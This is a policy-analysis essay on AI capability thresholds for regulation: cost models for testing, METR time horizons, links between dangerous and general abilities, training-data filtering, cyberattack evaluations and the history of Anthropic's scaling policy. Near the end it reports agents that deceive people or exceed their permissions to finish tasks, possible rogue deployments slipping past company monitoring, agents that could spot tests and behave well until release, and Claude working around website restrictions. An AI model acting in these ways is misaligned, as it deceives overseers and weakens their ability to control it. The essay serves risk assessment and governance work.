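If a unit is $2 million, METR's ceiling for an evaluation, then 243 units is $486 million. METR's template suggests counting a risk as catastrophic if it could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing $3 billion of damage, *X* would be $300 million, or 150 units, and testing first would be the best policy. With a 10% chance of $10 billion in damage, *X* would be 500 units, and the regulator should restrict all 17. People who disagree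 by a factor of three about the size of a disaster that has never happened could easily favor different policies.

The cost of restrictions matters nearly as much. If the regulator tests first, it avoids restricting 13 models, but it has to run 17 rounds of tests and misses one model. If each restriction cost 200 units instead of 20, which is plausible for a company's best-selling model, restricting all 17 would be the better policy only if *X* exceeded 2,583 units.

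The quality of the tests matters too. If the tests have a chance *m* of missing each dangerous model, two stages cost 117 − 40*m* + 2*mX* on average, and restricting everything is better only if

$$X > \frac{223 + 40m}{2m}$$

| Chance of missing each dangerous model | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm above which restricting all 17 is cheaper | 2,250 | 1,135 | 466 | 243 |

With only 20 models, the horizon trigger itself saves very little, because testing the other three would take only three more units. The trigger is worth having when many models fall below the threshold. If a regulator were responsible for 1,000 models and only 17 crossed it, the regulator would use 17 units on tests instead of 1,000. METR's template is likewise meant to spare developers well behind the frontier from running expensive evaluations on models that are very unlikely to need them.

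### What could go wrong in the second stage

METR itself raised the most obvious worry, which is that a developer writing new tests after its model has crossed a threshold, with a release date approaching, will be under intense pressure to write tests that the model passes. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes this as motivated reasoning. Without anyone having to lie, staff dismiss the first warning as a false alarm and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, partly by adding tests that support it. In the table above, pressure that raised the chance of a miss from 10% to 50% would cut the break-even harm from 1,135 units to 243.

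The developer could write the second-stage tests and their pass marks before the trigger fires, but those tests could miss unexpected risks. METR wanted new tests because people discover such risks once they have a new model to examine. A sensible rule would let the developer add tests after the trigger fires, but not drop or relax any it had already promised. Outsiders also need to check the results, and METR asked for scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public.

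The EU has the legal power to do this checking, but it may not have enough staff. Uuk's newsletter describes a November open letter in which several organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. One of those organisations, Pour Demain, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Until the EU has roughly that many, the second stage will depend heavily on the companies' honesty.

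People also stop listening to alarms that go off all the time. If most flagged models turn out to be harmless, a manager may come to treat the tests as paperwork and give them to whoever is least busy. This is a real risk, but a trigger can be useful without frightening anyone. Most cars pass their annual inspection, but drivers still go because the law requires it, and the mechanic is supposed to check the brakes on every car with the same care. A failed second-stage test is the alarm people need to take seriously, and in the example two out of five of those alarms are correct. Developers can also avoid needless repetition by testing at set intervals, as in the template, rather than after every minor update.

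The hardest problem is that the tests may be unable to rule out danger. Under the template, an uncertain result is a reason for restrictions, which is cautious but could become expensive. If the tests cleared none of the 17 models, the regulator would spend 17 units on tests and 340 on restrictions, and would have done better to skip the tests. But testing all 17 models costs less than restricting one, so testing is worthwhile if it correctly clears even one harmless model.

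Everything depends on "correctly". Bova and colleagues model how tests miss a dangerous model when they thin out at higher levels of danger. Each level of danger *u* has a test sensitivity *r*(*u*), the rate at which tests detect danger at that level. If the threshold is at level *a* and the model has reached level *b*, the chance that testing misses the crossing altogether is

$$P(\text{miss}) = e^{-\int_a^b r(u)\,du}$$

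If a threshold is at level 5 and a model is at level 10, a steady sensitivity of 0.5 gives a chance of a miss of *e*^−2.5, or 8%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has had the time or money to build harder tests, the chance rises to 41%. Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause gaps like this, since companies put most of their resources into releasing better models sooner. A developer therefore needs to spend part of its testing budget on tests well above the threshold, as well as on tests of whether models have just reached it.

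More tests won't help against the agents that Cohen and colleagues want to ban, because those agents could recognise a test and behave well until they are released. A two-stage approach is better suited to misuse, where the evaluator mainly needs to know what a model can do for a person who asks. Even there, someone could steal a flagged model before testing ends, so the developer should protect it against theft in the meantime.

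A second stage also has to measure something different from the first. If the hazard tests mostly measured general skill at coding and laboratory work, nearly every model flagged by the horizon trigger would fail them, and companies would pay for both the tests and the restrictions.

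## Whether dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones

A hazard test may measure only general skill, depending on how models acquire their abilities. If any training that makes a model better at coding, biology and planning also makes it better at helping with attacks and weapons, targeted thresholds will burden the same products as a general trigger. But if developers can leave the dangerous abilities out, a horizon threshold will also burden companies that have done so.

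Abilities can be correlated and still be separable. They are correlated if models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, and separable if a developer can give a model one without the other at a reasonable cost. For example, height and weight are correlated, but people can lose weight without getting shorter.

### How closely hazards follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ordinary ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capability score using principal components analysis, the method Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for the EU. That score captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base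 models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into an assistant.

They then ranked the chat models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that two rankings are identical. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as fairly harmless stand-ins for what an attacker would need to know.

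| Hazard | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | 87.5% |
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 86.0% |
| Chemical knowledge | 81.1% |
| Sycophancy (repeating a user's preferred answer) | 66.8% |
| Power-seeking in text adventure games | 46.1% |
| Giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards | 28–43% |

To see how high the figures for knowledge are, compare them with the 12 ordinary tests. The share of variance that the capability score captures equals the average squared correlation between that score and the tests:

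$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} r_i^2 = 0.708$$

An ordinary test typically has a correlation of about 84% with the capability score (the square root of 0.708 is 0.84). The three tests of dangerous knowledge therefore measure general ability about as well as a typical test of mathematics or reading, though the comparison is rough because the table uses rankings and the formula uses scores. Biological knowledge was even more closely correlated with training compute, at 91%, which is some support for using compute as a trigger. Models' behavior was much less closely correlated with general ability than their knowledge was.

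These models are now very old, but the pattern has continued. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a model's mathematics score predicts its coding score nearly as well as another coding test does. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a similar pattern in people. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has.

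These figures overstate how well general ability identifies dangerous models among the leading ones. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with at least 140 times as many, and a model that much larger is better at almost everything. Epoch AI likewise warns that correlations look higher when a benchmark covers models released years apart, and gives METR's time horizons as an example. A standard formula shows what happens when the range of models narrows:

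$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation among all models, *r′* is the correlation within the narrower group, and *u* is the spread of general ability in that group divided by the spread among all models. If *r* is 0.85 and the leading models vary a quarter as much as all models do, *r′* is only 0.37. General ability might therefore distinguish a tiny model from a leading one very reliably but be a poor guide to which of six leading models is the most dangerous. This fits the earlier finding that horizon is better at clearing models than at picking out the dangerous ones.

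#### Similar trends at different levels

Two abilities can also be correlated while being at very different levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the horizon measure beyond software, where horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, but the horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

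Suppose horizons for visual computer use are 64 times shorter than those for software, which is within the range METR estimated. A factor of 64 is six doublings, so computer use would reach any given level three and a half years after software if both horizons double every seven months, or two years after if they double every four months. The two horizons would be almost perfectly correlated throughout that period. A regulator who inferred from the correlation that an eight-hour horizon in software meant an eight-hour horizon in everything else would expect that level in computer use years too early.

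An AI's skill at planning a biological attack might rise with its software ability year after year and still be far behind or ahead of it. A regulator would therefore have to measure the dangerous skill directly at least once to know where to set a general capability threshold.

### Two explanations for the same correlation

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal components analysis of newer and harder benchmarks, in which one large component explains about half the variance. Every benchmark that contributes much to this component does so positively. The post offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at all sorts of tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers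 want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Let *H* be a model's score on a test of dangerous virology, above what guessing would give. It depends on general ability *G* and on how much virology text *V* the model has read:

$$H = aG + bV$$

Developers who train on the open web mostly collect text of every kind together, so a larger model reads more virology along with more of everything else. Suppose that, in suitable units, *V* equals *G* for every model. Then *H* = (*a* + *b*)*G*, and the correlation between danger and general ability is perfect whatever *a* and *b* are. Now a developer removes all the virology text from the training data of a model with a general ability of 80:

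| | *a* | *b* | Score with virology text | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly general ability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80 | 72 |
| Mostly virology text | 0.1 | 0.9 | 80 | 8 |

A regulator could not learn which row is true by studying ordinary models, however many there were, because *V* never varies separately from *G* in them. To find out, someone would have to train a model differently and observe the result.

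Developers sometimes do this for commercial reasons. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was high for models that were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic deliberately concentrated on coding agents. This is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's extra work on coding did not make Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI does not consider it strong evidence, because the component was only borderline statistically significant.

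### Removing biological knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones in biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training data.

The filter worked in up to two stages. The first checked each training document for terms on a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, and the filter kept them without further checks. The strictest version removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering added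 less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models had to assess each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no net loss in general ability outside biology.

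Nearly all of the measured knowledge depended on *V* in the equation. In 2024, biological knowledge had one of the highest correlations with general ability of any hazard. A year later, a fairly crude filter removed most of that knowledge.

The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. Defences that developers add after training often fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still substantially resisted relearning it. This training took 17 hours on two chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle for an attacker. Finding good material might be, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to obtain.

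The most important weakness of filtering was that it removed facts but not the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. An agent with a search engine might therefore recover much of what it was missing. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would then add little, because a person could use the same search engine. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the task requires combining 50 papers that a novice could find but not understand. Another defence, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, prevented models from using documents in this way. No combination of defences worked against further training and helpful documents together.

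The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

The experiment leaves the effect of filtering on legitimate biology less certain than its effect on other abilities. The strict filter discarded more than 8% of the documents, and papers on how viruses spread are useful to people who design vaccines. The models were also small even by the standards of 2025, were not trained as assistants, and were tested only on answering questions. A much larger model might work out some missing facts from general biology, in which case *a* would grow as models improve.

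### Removing hacking skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI made a similar comparison for cyberattacks on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made this model by training its earlier Kimi K3 much further, including with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Moonshot intended to let anyone download the model, so it could not rely on safeguards on its own servers.

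Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily as this extra training increased. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the release version but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted a task as solved if the model produced a working attack within three attempts.

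Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5%. Removing that material reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

Percentages near 100 can hide real differences, and the model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If we measure progress in log-odds instead, as METR does for time horizons, the cuts removed about 27% of the gain. On either scale, most of the new hacking ability remained.

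The released model was still an excellent product. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which put it below a rival open model from DeepSeek that scored 85.7%. Moonshot therefore met its stated aim of not advancing what freely available models could do in cyberattacks, but someone who wanted to attack a company would hardly notice the difference between 81% and 90.5%.

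Moonshot removed security material only from the later stages of training. Kimi K3 had already been trained on whatever security text was in its original data, and K3.1 Pro inherited what K3 had learned. A sixth therefore probably underestimates how much hacking skill depends on security material. Some of the rest may come from general coding tasks, which involve finding and fixing faults and so give practice for hacking.

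### Hacking skill as a by-product

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming rather than something developers explicitly train for.

AISI's main evidence is how quickly leading models have improved at breaking into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

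AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. Earlier networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, this one had stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

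| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do under favourable conditions, not what the public can do with them. They are still remarkable, because AISI had expected the network to last much longer and because, within one generation, models went from always failing to always succeeding.

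The way the models succeeded fits AISI's explanation. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its networks. An engineer finding out why a payment system loses one transaction in a million does all of these things. It is hard to imagine a coding agent that does this job very well but cannot investigate a network at all.

But AISI tested finished models, so its results can't show what caused the improvement. OpenAI may have given Astra a lot of security training, since it also wants to sell the model to defenders. To find out, someone would need to compare versions of Astra with and without that training, as Moonshot did with its own model. The strongest evidence that hacking skill is mostly a by-product is therefore that five-sixths of it survived Moonshot's cuts, although the result on AISI's network is much more dramatic.

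#### A model that was better at everything else

Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks but weak at hacking, so the two abilities don't always come together. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, K3 completed one simulated network attack, but the simulation had a planted attack route and no defenders. TechInformed reports that K3 never gained full control on 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The models most skilled at cyberattacks did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

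K3 may be weak at hacking because of its training data. The American government's science adviser accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and The Decoder notes that K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusation. Moonshot may have separated programming ability from hacking ability by accident, because Anthropic's safeguards block many hacking requests and Fable's answers would therefore contain plenty of good programming but few attacks.

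The separation did not last into the next version, which solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks even though the company had deliberately removed security material. A gap between useful and dangerous ability may close as general ability rises, much as someone who has never picked a lock could work out how after training as a mechanical engineer.

### Knowledge and skill

The two interventions suggest that hazards that depend mainly on knowledge are easier to separate than hazards that depend mainly on skill:

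| | O'Brien and colleagues | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Biological knowledge | Exploiting software flaws |
| Size of model | 6.9 billion parameters | About 3 trillion |
| Stage of removal | From the start of training | Later training only |
| Test | Factual questions | Working attacks |
| Result | About chance on the harder version | 81% instead of 90.5% |

Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation for biology (87.5%) and cybersecurity (86.0%), so anyone who relied on it would have wrongly expected the two to be equally hard to remove.

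The difference has a plausible explanation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training text. A model that has never read how a particular virus behaves can't easily deduce it from unrelated text. Attacking software, by contrast, mostly requires reading unfamiliar code, noticing what its author overlooked, and trying again after a failure. Almost every programming task teaches those skills, so a developer couldn't remove them without also removing the model's ability to program.

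However, the table shows how much else differed between the studies. Moonshot's cuts might have looked more effective if tested with multiple-choice questions about known software flaws, and O'Brien and colleagues' filter might have looked less effective if tested on a large model planning a real biology project. A fair comparison would involve training one large model several times from scratch, with biology removed from one version and computer security from another, and testing factual knowledge and practical work in both fields. Few organisations could afford this, and those few also have products to release. The conclusion about knowledge and skill is reasonable, but so far it rests on two very different experiments.

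Filtering training data may work better for some hazards than for others. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns what someone with a science degree could do with a model's help. Lack of knowledge is a large part of what stops such a person, so filtering could help a good deal. The threshold for new weapons concerns replacing a rare specialist, whose value lies partly in judgment about experiments no one has tried. A model might acquire that judgment from ordinary biology and chemistry, so filtering should be less effective against new weapons, although the possible harm is greater.

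How a model tends to behave is a separate question from what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who removed toxic or other harmful text from training data. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model has to understand bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Deleting stories about robots that resist shutdown probably can't remove a model's tendency to do the same. However, behaviour was least closely related to general ability in Ren and colleagues' data, and GPT-6 Astra stayed away from decoy systems that the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter. Developers may therefore be able to change behaviour through training even where filtering fails.

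#### Detecting a hazard and removing it

A general capability threshold works as a trigger only if dangerous abilities tend to arrive together with useful ones in the models that companies build. Whether the two can be separated matters afterwards, when the developer has to decide what to do about a dangerous ability.

If companies succeed in separating dangerous abilities from useful ones, a general trigger becomes less accurate. Suppose ten companies build agents with eight-hour horizons, and all ten agents know enough virology to be dangerous. A horizon trigger that leads to biology tests has no false alarms. If eight of the companies successfully filter their training data, eight of the trigger's ten alarms become false. The trigger also gives companies no reason to filter, because their models have to take the tests either way. A threshold on biological ability would reward the eight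 companies, because their models would fall below it.

If most hacking skill comes with general coding skill, a targeted threshold for hacking that is low enough to catch dangerous models early will also catch most good coding agents, just as the critic fears a horizon threshold would. The developer can't remove the hacking ability without ruining the product, so it has to control who uses the model, as OpenAI did with Astra. Developers can't do this with models that anyone can download.

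## What earlier horizon thresholds would have flagged

If horizon thresholds mostly catch harmless coding agents, the ones already written down should have done so. METR and Anthropic wrote down three horizon levels between 2023 and 2025, and leading models have since passed at least two.

The lowest figure is one hour, which METR (2024) called a "very conservative" bound in its example protocol. Anthropic's level was a set of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The highest figure, 20 hours, comes from METR's November 2025 judgment that agents with shorter horizons were not yet capable of the dangers it was assessing. METR never proposed 20 hours as a threshold, and a longer horizon shows only that this argument for safety no longer applies.

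### When models crossed each level

| Level | First model measured above it | METR added the result | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| 2 hours | OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours, first published as 14.5 |
| 20 hours | Possibly Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Too long for METR's tests to measure reliably |

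The order of the models is more reliable than the dates. Most of the error in a horizon comes from the choice of tasks, and METR points out that this error affects different models in much the same way. A set of tasks that suited AI would lengthen every horizon and move every crossing earlier. Since o3 was close to two hours, a small revision could make it, instead of GPT-5, the first model past that level.

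The ranges are very wide. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record* gives METR's original 95% confidence interval for the model as six to nearly 98 hours, so even this model might not have passed eight hours. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a later figure of about 12 hours, which fits METR's March correction. Other statistical models would probably give results within the existing ranges, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

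Claude Opus 4.5, which came out between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, is a more extreme case. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's interval as one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes two, eight and 20 hours. METR did not believe the upper end and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks. According to a comment on the post, the model succeeded on a quarter of tasks lasting two to four hours, but on about half of those lasting four to 16. Whether it could do "2–8 hour tasks" therefore depended a good deal on which tasks an evaluator picked.

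Under METR's 2024 protocol, a developer must treat a doubtful case as above the threshold. Kwa and colleagues measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 50 minutes. If that measurement could be off by a factor of two, the true horizon could have been 100 minutes, so the one-hour bound would have applied to this model too. In effect, the bound would have applied to any model with a measured horizon above half an hour.

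The one-hour bound also used METR's older level-based score instead of a fitted curve. The difference matters little for an agent whose success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. An agent with a fitted horizon of one hour scores about 61 minutes on the older measure, assuming the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples and tasks spread evenly across the levels. The two measures could differ much more for an agent whose success varies unevenly with task length.

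METR's 228-task suite can't be used to determine when a model first reached a 20-hour horizon. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours, which suggests that the model was near or above that level. METR already had a hint of the problem in November 2025, when it combined the best result that any agent had achieved on each task of its earlier suite. This hypothetical agent had a horizon of only about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some flawed tasks. METR was therefore treating 20 hours as a reassuring level without evidence that its tests could detect a model reaching it. The much longer tasks in its November 2026 update should help.

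### Anthropic's 2–8 hour tasks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate autonomously. The 2–8 hour tasks were the test for replication.

Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders. In one, the agent had to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and spread it on a small test network with almost no defences. In another, it had to exploit a flaw in a test server. But a third was to add an administration page to Flask, a popular tool for building websites. Anthropic noted that this task involved no tricks, and any company selling a coding agent would want the agent to pass it.

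#### How sensitive the 2023 test was

An agent passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. This made the test much more sensitive than "two to eight hours" suggests. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{pass a task}) = 1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

which reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%. With a slope of 0.6, an agent has a 6.7% chance of success on a four-hour task if its 50% horizon is about 11 minutes.

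But real tries are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent usually either always succeeds at a given task or always fails. If this were true of every task, ten tries would be no better than one, and the agent would need a horizon of about four hours. Anthropic's trigger was somewhere between 11 minutes and four hours, so nobody can say exactly which model would have crossed it first. Anthropic deliberately chose a low level to leave a safety buffer.

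#### From trigger to checkpoint

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its systems secure enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model and states could do so only at significant expense. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the underlying promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. But if Anthropic paused, investigated and found that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training.

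In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the policy with a second version, which made the 2–8 hour tasks a checkpoint for more testing but not stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had first wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and now believed that abilities at this level did not need ASL-3 protections. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to too much caution.

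The May 2025 version used the checkpoint partly to rule out Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic considered them ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks. If a model could, Anthropic would test for the thresholds directly, publish an update and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. Even this milder response would require many staff, since Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to take about 5–10% of its employees.

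| Version | Role of the 2–8 hour tasks | Response when a model can do them |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One of two routes to ASL-3 | Stronger security, or a pause until it is ready |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Checkpoint | More tests and faster preparation |
| July 2026 | None | None |

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outpaced safety research, partly because an executive thought a unilateral commitment made no sense while competitors raced ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

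The July 2026 version mentions the checkpoint only in its list of past changes. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but no strong argument that the risk is contained. It also writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, which would be close to what the checkpoint was.

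#### Was the change a weakening?

Critics of the October 2024 version objected mainly to the loss of a numerical threshold. Outsiders could at least ask whether a model had passed half of the tasks. They would find it much harder to check whether Anthropic has made a convincing case that a model falls short of an entry-level researcher, especially when the company's chief executive and its own safety officer make the final decision. Critics had also expected the policy to become more precise as Anthropic learned more about its models, but it became less precise. Some thought Anthropic's commitments meant little if the company could revise them when they became inconvenient.

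In Anthropic's defence, the old test was less definite than it looked, because its tasks were only examples that Anthropic had said it would almost certainly change. The newer policy was more specific about which attackers Anthropic's security had to stop. It also isn't obvious that Anthropic changed the rule to spare a particular model, since it did so at least six months before METR measured a time horizon close to two hours for any model.

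The critics still have the better case about how Anthropic removed the trigger. The 2023 policy already had a procedure for false alarms, which required Anthropic to pause and study a real model before relaxing the test. Anthropic instead removed the trigger in advance, without that evidence. Some critics later wanted the 2–8 hour level restored as a proper threshold, so that Anthropic would have practised applying its policy before a model could replace its researchers.

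A targeted threshold led to similar protections about three months before METR measured a two-hour horizon. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards, including stronger security, with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons.

### A model that METR cleared

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a useful test of the 2–8 hour level. Its horizon of two hours 42 minutes was within that range, but METR still judged it low-risk for both dangers it assessed, rogue replication and a tenfold speed-up of AI research.

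METR checked whether it had badly underestimated the model. The estimated horizon rose to three hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven flawed tasks, and to three hours 50 minutes when it counted runs in which the model cheated. All of these figures are within Anthropic's range, although the confidence interval extended down to 75 minutes.

METR then projected the trend forward by generating many plausible growth rates from past results, allowing for OpenAI having had similar models before releasing them, and taking a figure near the top of the resulting projections. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours. At that level, agents would still fail at least half the time on projects such as writing a text adventure game from a specification or rebuilding an old Flash game by playing it.

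If METR was right, a 2–8 hour trigger would have raised a false alarm for these two dangers. But METR did not assess misuse or sabotage inside AI companies, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that the company had not trained the model to hide information from evaluators. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve what METR published.

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, close to the worst case METR had projected for two months later. This does not refute METR's forecast, because the forecast covered only OpenAI and Opus 4.6 came from Anthropic. But it does show that clearing one developer's models provides little evidence of how soon another's will need attention.

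The longest time horizon METR was willing to clear had also risen from one hour to nearly 20 hours in 20 months. The two judgments are not directly comparable, because the 2025 one covered fewer dangers and a limited period. METR also had a good reason to be less worried, because it had seen that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than in tests. But a critic could fairly ask whether METR would have raised the level if the leading models still had horizons of ten minutes.

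### What followed the crossings

#### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

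METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It adds that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The evidence on means resembles the evidence on usefulness. Agents did significant engineering work at the companies and completed some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A task horizon measured on self-contained software work would reflect the strengths but largely miss the weaknesses, which were a large part of why the danger was small.

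On motive, METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality.

These conclusions don't necessarily contradict METR's view that agents needed horizons above 20 hours to be dangerous, because the horizon at which an agent becomes dangerous depends on what people have given it access to. An agent that replicates outside a company must obtain computers, pay for them and defend them against people who want to shut it down. An agent inside an AI company already has access to powerful computers, so it may need much less skill to start something unauthorised.

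METR had more editorial freedom than in its assessment of OpenAI's model because the companies had no right to approve the final report. But they could redact private information, or withdraw silently before approving its use. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. It expected larger and more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

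#### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

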